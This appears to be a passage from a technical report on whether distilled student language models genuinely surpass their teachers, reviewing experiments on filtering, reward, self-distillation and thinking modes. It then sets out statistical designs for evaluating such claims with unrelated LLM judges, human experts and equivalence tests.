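Students have also beaten their teachers on tasks with checkable answers, where the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. A student that copied its teacher exactly would make the same mistakes just as often, so something else must explain its lead. Developers may have removed the teacher's wrong answers from the training data, or rewarded the student for correct ones. Copying may have averaged out the teacher's random errors. The student may also have started from a base model that was already better in some respect, or specialised in one task at the expense of others.

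### Removing the teacher's mistakes

Suppose a teacher attempts 100 problems. It solves 40 easy ones 90% of the time, 40 medium ones 50% of the time and 20 hard ones 20% of the time, so it gets about 60 right. A student that learned to copy all 100 answers would also be right about 60% of the time. If the developer checks the answers and discards the wrong ones, the student trains only on correct solutions. But only four of those 60 solutions are to hard problems, so the student has few examples of the problems the teacher is worst at. If the teacher instead makes eight attempts at each problem, it should produce at least one correct solution to about 96 of the 100, including about 17 of the hard ones.

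*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much filtering out incorrect solutions matters in self-distillation, where the teacher is an earlier version of the student, so any improvement puts the student ahead of its teacher. After light training on 300 introductory programming solutions, Qwen3-4B solved about a fifth of a set of new problems. The researchers had it write many more solutions, then retrained it on sets of 1,300 in which they controlled the share that were correct, meaning they passed every test. The student's gain was almost exactly proportional to that share: 7.39 percentage points when all the solutions were correct, 5.37 at three quarters, 3.59 at half and 1.89 at a quarter.

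In a separate comparison that held the number of training examples constant, discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem changed the result by 0.03 points, while letting in one wrong solution in four lowered it by 1.58 points. A strict filter is therefore safer than a lenient one, as long as it leaves enough solutions to train on.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, in which a student learned nearly as much from reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers as from correct ones. The difference may be due to the kind of training text. A long trace contains examples of useful habits, such as checking a step, even when its answer is wrong, but a student can learn much less from a short program that fails its tests.

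### Averaging out random mistakes

A student can also improve on a teacher whose mistakes are random, without any filter. *Transcendence* (2024) describes such a teacher as

p(y | x) = ρ / |Y| + (1 − ρ) · f*(y | x)

Here f* always answers question x correctly, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and ρ is the share of the time that the teacher picks an answer at random. With ten possible answers, one of them correct, and ρ = 0.4, the teacher is right 64% of the time and gives each wrong answer 4% of the time. A student that has learned these probabilities can be sampled at a lower temperature τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the student is right 97% of the time.

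If the teacher is a language model, though, it would also be right 97% of the time at that temperature, so the student has beaten the answers the teacher happened to give without necessarily beating the teacher's best answers.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the errors must be uncorrelated and the test must stay within the range of the training questions. If a teacher answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's share to 69%.

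### Rewarding correct answers

A different team from the one behind *daDPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, combined a vote among the teacher's answers with reinforcement learning. Their teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and their student had 3 billion. The method needs no answer key:

1. The teacher answers each training question many times at low temperature. If one answer makes up more than 70% of the attempts, the team treats it as correct.
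2. The student trains on the teacher's solutions that reach that answer.
3. The student writes 30 solutions of its own to each question, and the team trains a reward model mainly to tell those that match the teacher's majority answer from those that do not.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the student to earn more reward, including on questions where the teacher had no clear majority.

| Training of the 3B student | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
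|---|---|---|---|
| None, only examples in the prompt | 72.48% | 45.48% | 29.62% |
| All the teacher's solutions | 79.75% | 62.85% | 31.78% |
| Only solutions that match the majority answer | 79.91% | 62.86% | 34.50% |
| Reward without the teacher's solutions | 80.36% | 64.19% | 36.08% |
| Filtered solutions, then reward | 83.02% | 64.24% | 40.02% |
| 8B teacher | 80.97% | 68.19% | 39.88% |

When trained by imitation alone, the student scored below its teacher on every test. Filtering out the teacher's mistakes barely helped on GSM8K, where there were few to remove, and helped more on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. The student outscored its teacher only when training combined filtered solutions with reward.

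The leads are small. The GSM8K lead is 27 of 1,319 questions, about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. The MMLU-Pro lead of 0.14 points is about one question in 700, which is a tie. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters taught the same student, the student scored 82.64% on GSM8K, more than ten points below that teacher. The student scored near 83% with either teacher, so whether it beat its teacher depended mostly on how good the teacher was.

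The reward can also come from checking answers against a key. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, modified on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, to give more weight to the teacher's corrections that seemed likely to lead to correct answers. In simplified form, the weight on each correction is

w = clip( 1 + λ · (g · ∇R), 0.001, 3 )

Here g is the change that the teacher's score for one token would make to the student's parameters, and ∇R is the direction of change that would most increase the student's rate of correct answers. The team estimated ∇R by checking eight attempts at each problem. If g and ∇R point the same way, their product is positive and the correction gets more weight. The constant λ controls how much more, and the clip function keeps the weight within its limits.

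They tested a student with 1.7 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and a 4-billion-parameter student against a copy of itself that had already had further reinforcement learning:

| Mathematics test | 1.7B student | 4B teacher | 4B student | 4B teacher after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.6% | 22.5% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.5% | 16.9% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
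| AMC | 56.9% | 60.5% | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| Minerva | 24.6% | 27.1% | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.4% | 43.7% | 58.5% | 57.7% |
| Average | 35.0% | 34.1% | 57.8% | 55.2% |

The smaller student beat the teacher on three of the five tests, and its average lead was under a point. When the team trained it on programming instead, it averaged 48.4%, below the teacher's 52.7%. The same-size student's lead is more convincing because it holds on all five tests.

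Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps of a 50-step run and reported the one that did best on the test sets. They did not choose among versions of the teachers, so lucky selection may explain part of the 0.9-point lead. Luck is a poor explanation for the method's advantage over ordinary on-policy distillation, because they selected checkpoints the same way for that method and the smaller student still reached only 25.3%. Adding a reward to the ordinary method raised this to 25.6%, so how the team used the reward mattered more than just adding one.

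Reinforcement learning after distillation has also put students ahead of much larger teachers on some tests. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into students with up to 70 billion. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), four of these students trail R1 on every listed test. Nvidia then trained the 14-billion-parameter student further with reinforcement learning. This raised its score on HMMT, a university-run mathematics competition for schools, from 31.7% to 46.4%, above R1's 41.7%. But the student still trailed R1 on six other measures, including both years of AIME and LiveCodeBench.

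Nvidia's later *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter student, trained by imitation and then several stages of reinforcement learning, beat its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, on every competitive programming benchmark tested. The developers scored only problems released after August 2024, the cutoff for their training data, including some from as late as mid-2025. Leaked test questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result is one of the best examples of a student overtaking a strong teacher, though only in competitive programming.

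### A teacher with its reasoning switched off

In *Dr. OPD*, Wang and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before answering, for both students and teachers. This limits the results in a way the scores don't show. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for three Qwen3 models without this extra training. In order of model size, the scores come from *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

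| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.0% | 81.4% |

*Dr. OPD* raised the small student to 25.6% on this test, past the teacher's 22.5%, but only with the teacher's thinking switched off, which is its much weaker mode. With thinking on, the untrained student would have scored about 47% and the teacher about 74%. The three sources used different settings, but the gaps between the modes are too large for that to matter.

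A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. On AIME 2025, the teacher Qwen3-4B scored 42.6% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, because more than half of its answers were cut off. With 64,000 tokens it scored 68.5%. A student that reasons more briefly could look better than this teacher at the lower limit and much worse at the higher one.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) notes that recent studies of on-policy distillation report Qwen3's scores with thinking off, although its developers did not tune that mode well for reasoning. Gains made with thinking off also do not reliably carry over when thinking is turned on. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), Qwen3-4B was trained with thinking off to learn from a copy of itself that could see a solution. With thinking on, the trained model scored 64.0% on AIME 2025, while the original model scored 67.4%.

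Ding and Zhang's results suggest that the teacher may contribute little in such experiments. They compared the teacher's scores for the student's final answers with whether those answers were correct. The largest teacher, with 235 billion parameters, marked down 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and applied a fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens that the student had given the lowest probability. The student improved about as much as with a teacher. A version with larger penalties where the student was less certain raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 from 13.4% to 48.9%, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 32.1%.

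That 48.9% is close to the 46.6% that the untrained model scores with thinking on, and training also made the model's answers much longer. Much of the gain may therefore have come from restoring reasoning that turning thinking off had suppressed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also raised the score of a reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from another developer, from 71.9% to 77.3%. In either case, a student trained with this method could overtake a teacher without learning much from it.

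### Teachers no better than the student

A student may also be better than its teacher from the start. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* tested this in pretraining, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student that read 50 billion tokens of text and 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. The student minimised

L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · L_teacher

where L_text measures its errors in predicting real text, L_teacher is its KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and α sets the balance between them.

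One of the weaker teachers, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, averaged 37.8% on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The student scored 40.1% without any teacher, so it was already ahead. Learning partly from this teacher raised the student's accuracy by about half a point, or 1.3% in relative terms. The experiment shows that a worse model can still be a useful teacher, but it does not show that distillation lets students overtake better teachers.

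A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed improved the student's accuracy by 1.5%, again in relative terms. The student also needed real text. When it learned only from this teacher's probabilities (α = 1), its accuracy was 0.9% lower than with no teacher. The 1.5% gain is uncertain because the researchers reported the best of six values of α, chosen on the same benchmarks. In 2018, *Born-Again Networks* had already reported that image-recognition models could improve by learning from teachers with the same architecture.

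Better teachers improved the student more but still outscored it. A teacher of the same size, trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 43.2% and improved the student by 4.3%, to roughly 42%.

### Imitation with nothing added

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that students beat their teachers through imitation alone, with no reward or filter for correctness, though each teacher was an earlier version of the student itself. The Apple team had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, and all five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

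The student outperformed its teacher because of how the team sampled the training text. A higher temperature lets a model explore when several tokens are reasonable, as when it chooses an algorithm, but it causes mistakes when only one token is right, as when the model repeats a variable's name. Any single temperature is therefore a compromise. The team excluded the least likely tokens when generating the solutions, so the student learned to avoid them where only one token was right but still saw alternatives where there was a real choice.

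Changing the original model's temperature did not produce the same benefit. At its best setting, the original scored 43.5%, 11.8 points below the student. The team explored training and sampling settings on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result, but the student also gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems. The separate reasoning version of the model scored 66.1% before any self-distillation, which is higher than the student's score.

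The evidence that a student can beat a separate, stronger teacher through imitation alone is much weaker, and no published experiment appears to show it clearly on a checkable task. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student fell short of its teacher when it learned only from the teacher's solutions. In *Dr. OPD*, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 55.6% after ordinary on-policy distillation, compared with its teacher's 55.2%, a difference too small to count as a win. GAD's leads were slightly larger, but they came from a model judge.

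### Specialists and questions seen in training

Training a small student on one task can put it ahead of a more general teacher on that task alone. The Berkeley team's narrow imitation training improved their student's answers to factual questions, though not to ChatGPT's level. In the reward-distillation study by Zhang and colleagues, the student was trained on GSM8K's training problems and beat its teacher by two points on that benchmark. It trailed by four on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of the same kind of problem. A general improvement in mathematics should have carried over better to the altered problems.

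Training on test problems can inflate a student's apparent gains even more. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) trains a model to match a copy of itself that can also see a successful solution and any error messages. Its developers reported a 7.6% advantage over GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on LiveCodeBench. But they had trained on every problem in the benchmark and held back only half of each problem's test cases. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B gained 18.4 points on held-back test cases for problems it had trained on, but lost 2.5 points on new problems. GRPO produced a 3.7-point gain on the new problems.

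They also trained the model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over four runs:

| Trained on | SDPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, same subject | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +22.0 | −12.8 | +20.5 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | +36.4 | −16.6 | +27.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | +14.5 | −7.1 | +17.2 | +1.2 |
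| Physics | +13.9 | −12.5 | +13.2 | +0.9 |
| Use of software tools | −4.4 | +0.9 | +8.4 | −2.1 |

Self-distillation worked about as well as reinforcement learning within each science, and better in chemistry. After training on physics, the model scored 14 points higher in physics, but its average score for using software tools fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, a drop that testing only physics would have missed. The tool-use scores varied widely between runs.

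## What an independent evaluation would have to show

A student may score above its teacher because its answers are better, or because of bias in the judge, a checkpoint that scored well by chance, a teacher run in its weaker mode, or a base model that was already good before distillation. An evaluator can test most of these explanations in a single experiment if the claim is specific enough to be proven false.

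The claim "Our model outperforms GPT-4" is too vague to test unless it names the task, the people whose opinion counts and the size of the lead. For example, a developer might claim that people who send everyday English prompts to a chatbot prefer the student's answers to the teacher's in at least 53% of comparisons. The choice of people matters because a language learner might welcome Xwin-LM's long explanation of how to say "good evening" in French, while a traveller in a hurry would prefer GPT-4's single sentence. The size matters because a big enough test can detect a lead that no user would notice.

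### The design

The student, the teacher and the undistilled base model the student started from all answer the same prompts. The evaluator collects the prompts after training has ended and keeps them secret until the developer has chosen a checkpoint. Each model runs at the settings a user would choose, including its thinking mode and a generous limit on answer length.

The panel should include at least three judges from model families unrelated to the teacher, the student or one another, plus the related judge whose verdict is in dispute. Without the related judge, a different result could come from the new prompts instead of the new judges. Every judge compares each pair of models' answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Experts grade a subset of the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. The models also take tests with checkable answers in the subjects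 the claim covers.

| Element | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Undistilled base model as a third candidate | The student was as good as the teacher before distillation |
| New prompts | The student had trained on the test questions or close copies |
| Test set kept secret until the checkpoint is final | The developer picked a lucky checkpoint |
| Head-to-head comparison | The lead depends on the choice of reference opponent |
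| Both orders | The judge prefers whichever answer comes first |
| Several unrelated judges, all grading the same pairs | The related judge favours the student for reasons other than quality |
| Blinded experts | Model judges share a taste that people do not |
| Checkable tasks | The student writes more attractively but is no more often correct |
| Each model at its best settings | The evaluator handicapped the teacher |

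Length and style corrections can be applied to the same verdicts afterwards.

Comparing both orders also lets the evaluator spot unusable judges. Awuni and colleagues point out that if a judge has a stable preference between two answers and picks the preferred one with probability p each time, its verdict will flip between the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which can never exceed 50%. Their Gemma judge flipped on 78.8% of pairs, so random variation around a stable preference cannot explain its behaviour. If its choices depended only on position, it would have to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to flip that often. An evaluator should set a limit on the flip rate in advance and drop any judge that exceeds it before looking at which model won.

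Changing the panel afterwards would be another way to pick a favourable result. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed between a balanced panel of four families and panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate.

### An invented result: 54% and 47%

Suppose a student and its teacher answer 805 prompts. The student wins 54% of the comparisons when a related judge grades them, but an average of 47% when three unrelated judges do. Each figure has a margin of error of up to about 3.5 points, so the student's win under the related judge is statistically significant, while its average under the unrelated judges is compatible with a tie.

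The seven-point gap between the judges is probably not luck. All of them graded the same answers, so differences in the prompts cancel out. If the related judge disagrees with the majority of the others on 30% of the prompts, for instance, the gap has a margin of error of about four points. The developer cannot claim superiority on these results, because the lead disappears when the judge changes.

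The unrelated judges' results are consistent with a tie between student and teacher, but also with the student being several points behind, so they don't establish either.

The gap could also have a cause other than favouritism. The related judge may be the most capable of the four and recognise good answers that the others miss. The spread among the unrelated judges helps show whether its result is unusual. The result stands apart if they give the student 46%, 47% and 48%, but is within the ordinary range if they give 41%, 46% and 54%. Even a judge that stands apart may have no bias towards familiar text, since that bias should usually help the teacher more than the student. A preference for long answers, or a student trained on that judge's preferences, would explain the result better.

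The base model helps to show where the gap came from. In these two invented cases, the figures are win rates against the teacher:

| Candidate | Related judge | Unrelated judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, case 1 | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Base model, case 2 | 37% | 30% | 7 points |
| Student, both cases | 54% | 47% | 7 points |

In the first case, six of the seven points appeared during training, which is consistent with the student learning to produce answers that the related judge scores highly. In the second, the related judge's scores were already seven points higher than the independent judge's before distillation, perhaps because it rates the base model's style highly.

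Experts could settle more of the question by grading the roughly 240 prompts on which the related judge and the majority of the others disagree. If the experts side with the unrelated judges on most of these, the related judge's figure is too high. They should also grade a random sample of the remaining prompts, because judges can agree and all be wrong.

### How many prompts

With no ties, a win rate p measured on n prompts has a 95% margin of error of

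margin = 1.96 · √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

When two models are closely matched, a win rate measured on the 80 questions from Vicuna's launch has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The margin is 4.4 points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 3.5 points for AlpacaEval's 805.

Detecting a small lead takes more prompts than these margins suggest. About 2,400 prompts bring the margin down to two points, but a student with a true win rate of 52% would still miss significance half the time, since its measured rate is as likely to fall below 52% as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of d, the evaluator needs

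n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / d²

For a two-point lead, the evaluation would need about 4,900 prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives general advice on planning evaluations and reducing their statistical noise.

Adding judges does not make up for too few prompts. Even if ten judges grade each model's answers to the same 80 prompts, those prompts may happen to suit the student.

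### Showing parity

A test that finds no significant difference between a student and its teacher does not establish that they perform equally well. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, the two may really be alike, or the test may be too small or too noisy to tell them apart. A student that won only 33 of 80 comparisons, or 41%, would not differ significantly from its teacher. If that counted as parity, a developer could make parity easier to claim by running a smaller test.

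An equivalence test puts the burden on the developer. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as three points either side of 50%. The test then has to reject two hypotheses, that the true win rate is 47% or lower and that it is 53% or higher. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 47% and 53%. As Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains, combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes, shown here with invented results:

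| Prompts | Student's win rate | 90% interval | Conclusion with a three-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50.0% | 40.8% to 59.2% | Undetermined |
| 3,000 | 50.5% | 49.0% to 52.0% | Parity |
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% to 52.3% | A real lead, but too small to matter |
| 3,000 | 54.0% | 52.5% to 55.5% | A real lead, and no parity |

The first student has the most equal score of the four and the weakest evidence for parity.

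Parity takes slightly more prompts to show than a lead of the same size takes to detect. Applied to win rates, Lakens's formula for a margin of m and 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 0.25 / m²

| Size of lead or margin | Prompts to detect the lead | Prompts to show parity within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 857 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 2,380 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 5,350 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 21,400 |

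The last column assumes that the models are exactly equal. If the student's true win rate is 49%, showing parity within three points takes about 3,900 prompts instead of 2,380. A developer offering a cheaper model may need to show only that the student is not much worse, which requires testing only the lower limit. With a three-point margin, that takes about 1,720 prompts.

Chatbots have no standard margin, whereas drug regulators accept a generic medicine when the interval for its ratio to the original falls between 0.80 and 1.25. The evaluator has to choose a margin before seeing the results. Afterwards, researchers can always calculate the smallest margin their data would have passed, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures only as a limit on how large the difference could be. In one of its comparisons, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the smallest passing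 margin was 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper calls that result inconclusive.

Developers of compressed models, which use less memory than the originals, make similar parity claims. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 of these claims. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with the individual answers for the tasks on which it rested. Five lacked enough information for any numerical check. The audit shows that readers could not verify the claims, not that the claims were false.

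Two models with the same average score can also get different questions right. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems and found accuracies of 74.3% and 73.7%. The first version was right and the second wrong on 9.1% of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. Across 1,707 published comparisons, the share of questions on which two models differed was typically about five times the difference in their accuracy. A student could therefore match its teacher's score and still fail many questions the teacher gets right, which would matter to anyone planning to replace the teacher with the student.

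On checkable tasks, this disagreement also determines how many questions the evaluator needs. If two models get mostly the same questions right and wrong, comparing them question by question produces little noise. For MMLU, Singh calculates that testing parity within two points for a typical compressed model would take 2,164 questions if both models answered the same ones, and about 7,700 if each answered different ones. These figures are too low for 80% power. Singh's formula uses 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.282, so two equal models would pass only about 60% of the time. Correcting this raises the 2,164 to about 3,000. A student and teacher probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would take still more questions.

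Marking can affect the result more than any of this. When Singh changed the rule for extracting final answers from the same text by one model, its measured accuracy on the school problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An evaluator should check by hand that the extraction rule works equally well for the student and the teacher, since a rule that suits only the student's format could put the student ahead even if its answers were no better.

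### The case for keeping model judges

The main argument for model judges is that human grading is slow and expensive. If three experts each spent five minutes on each of 4,900 comparisons, they would need about 1,225 hours in total, and the evaluator would have to pay for that time again for the next student model. A model judge can grade the same answers cheaply, repeat the work with new instructions and give a reason for every verdict.

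Model judges' agreement with people is useful but limited. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, when two human annotators agreed on a verdict, the panel of four model judges matched it in 57.1% of cases, with ties allowed. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched in 42.1%. People are an imperfect standard too, as the two annotators often disagreed with each other. Model judges are therefore best used to cover many prompts, while experts check whether the judges' verdicts can be trusted.

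### Correcting a judge with human verdicts

Experts can also supply a numerical correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Applied to a student and teacher, it is

corrected win rate = (w + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Here w is the student's win rate according to the judge, s is how often the judge picks the student when experts prefer the student, and t is how often it picks the teacher when experts prefer the teacher.

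The related judge gave the student a 54% win rate. Suppose experts preferred the student in 100 comparisons and the teacher in another 100, and the judge agreed with them on 85 of the first 100 and 75 of the second. The corrected win rate is (0.54 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1), or 48%, so the student no longer leads.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 200 expert verdicts, the corrected figure has a margin of about 11 points, because any error in estimating s and t grows when divided by 0.6. Expert verdicts on 200 random comparisons, without any judge, would give a margin of about seven points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human verdicts alone, and a judge with these error rates does not do so in a close contest.

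Even with better methods, an evaluation would still need human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This will often be the case when the graded model is a leading commercial teacher or a student that rivals it.

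Reusing one correction for several models is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well Mistral Large, used as a judge, separated right from wrong answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A related judge is especially likely to have unequal error rates, because it may miss mistakes that it shares with one of the models. Experts should therefore label answers from the actual student and teacher, and an evaluator who scores the two separately needs a separate correction for each.

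### Other repairs

Li and colleagues tested five repairs on GPT-4's verdicts, using comparisons with human labels. Their measure of bias is zero for an even-handed judge:

| Repair | Bias measure |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |

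Contextual calibration adjusts the judge's scores after grading, using the bias it showed on a separate set of examples. It was the only fix with a large effect, but it left about two fifths of the bias. The descriptions of the test do not make clear whether GPT-4 was favouring its students or itself, so the result does not show which of these biases calibration would reduce. The failure of the prompt warning shows more clearly that asking a related judge to be fair does not replace finding another judge.

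Reference answers help when a question has a correct solution. In a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's failures in grading mathematics fell from 14 in 20 to 6 when it reasoned step by step without a reference, and to 3 when it was given reference answers. GPT-4 had written those references itself. If a teacher writes the references for its own student's test, an error that the student learned from the teacher may match the reference and count as correct. The references should therefore come from an answer key or an expert.

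A second model can also check the judge's verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained detectors that assess whether a verdict looks biased and explain why. The judge then reconsiders, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the cycle reaches a set limit. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, the accuracy of eight judges rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points.

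The largest gains came on a test of length bias in which the right option was a bare final answer and the wrong one was about a paragraph of reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, and GPT-4o's from 71.6% to 91.2%. The detector covers length, position, emotional tone and false claims about what most people prefer, but not family preference or preference leakage. It is also a student, because it learned from a larger model's explanations, so an evaluator would need to check which models it is related to.

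### What a panel can add

A panel of judges from different companies seems to solve the problem of relatedness, since each judge's bias should be outvoted by the rest. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli had nine judges from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

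effective votes = k / [ 1 + (k − 1) · φ ]

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The first five already provided 1.96, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. These results come from classification tasks, but a test on pairs of chatbot replies gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

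One good judge is not enough, because the best judge for a student and teacher may be a model related to them, and without human labels nobody knows which judge is best. Three or four unrelated judges should be enough to show how the result changes with the judge. They cannot replace human experts, because comparing the judges will not reveal a preference they all share.

Panels are also expensive if every judge grades every answer. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, assign judges in rotation, so that each answer has one judge but every judge grades the same number of answers. A harsh judge then lowers all the models' scores equally. With a random judge for each answer, the variance of a model's score, leaving aside the choice of questions, is

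(σ²_answer + σ²_judge + σ²_noise) / N

where N is the number of gradings, σ²_answer is how much a model's answers to one question vary in quality and σ²_judge is how much the judges differ in their average scores for that model. Full rotation removes the middle term.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that graded one another on MT-Bench. Using five gradings per question, they counted how often each method named a different top model from the one chosen by the full panel with all the data:

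| Method | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 20.0% |

Rotating judges is an easy improvement, but it measures the panel's average opinion, which may be wrong. It also dilutes favouritism without removing it. If one judge in five gives the student an undeserved ten points, the student's average score rises by two points, enough to decide a close contest. An evaluation comparing a student with its teacher should keep the related judge out of the rotation and report that judge's results separately.

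### Finding an unrelated judge

All of this assumes that the evaluator can tell which judges are unrelated. Developers don't disclose most training data, so a judge from another company may have learned from the teacher, directly or through a third model. Li and colleagues also note that the amount of distillation in a finished model is hard to measure. An evaluator can therefore list known relationships but can rarely prove that there are no others.

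The judge also has to be capable enough to catch the student's mistakes, or it may rate the student too generously. The models with the best-documented training data may not be capable enough to grade a leading commercial teacher.

One partial solution is to use a judge whose training ended before the teacher was released. It cannot have been trained on the teacher's public outputs, although the teacher may have been trained on the judge's outputs, or both on an older model's. Such a judge will usually be less capable than current ones, so experts should check its accuracy on the answers being graded.

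With open judges, the evaluator can measure familiarity directly. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each answer is to each judge. If the student's and the teacher's answers are equally predictable to a judge, familiarity is unlikely to be why it prefers one of them, whatever the models' history. Providers of closed judges seldom release the probabilities needed for this check.

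When the history is unknown, the honest description of a judge is "no known relation", and the experts' verdicts should carry more weight.

### Current practice

*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a careful check that stops short of the full design. The team needed to know whether synthetic reasoning traces resembled those of particular models. They had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash compare each real trace with two synthetic ones, one based on the same model's answer and one on another model's, and pick the closer match. They then repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, using the same pairs and instructions.

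Both judges favoured the matching trace for all five model families, and they agreed on about 70% of individual decisions. But the average gap between matching and non-matching traces shrank from 21.35 percentage points with Gemini as the judge to 13.05 with GPT, the second judge. For Qwen, it fell from 30.79 to 13.33. The average gap was still large after the change of judge, but a similar change might erase a student's one-point lead over its teacher.

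The check covers only how similar the traces are. Neither judge compared a student with its teacher, and the paper reports no human grading that could reveal a bias shared by both judges. Shen and colleagues measured their students' accuracy separately, on tasks with checkable answers, but used only one response per question from a single run. Using two judges is still better than using one, and most of the published claims that a student matched or beat its teacher could also have been tested with a second judge.
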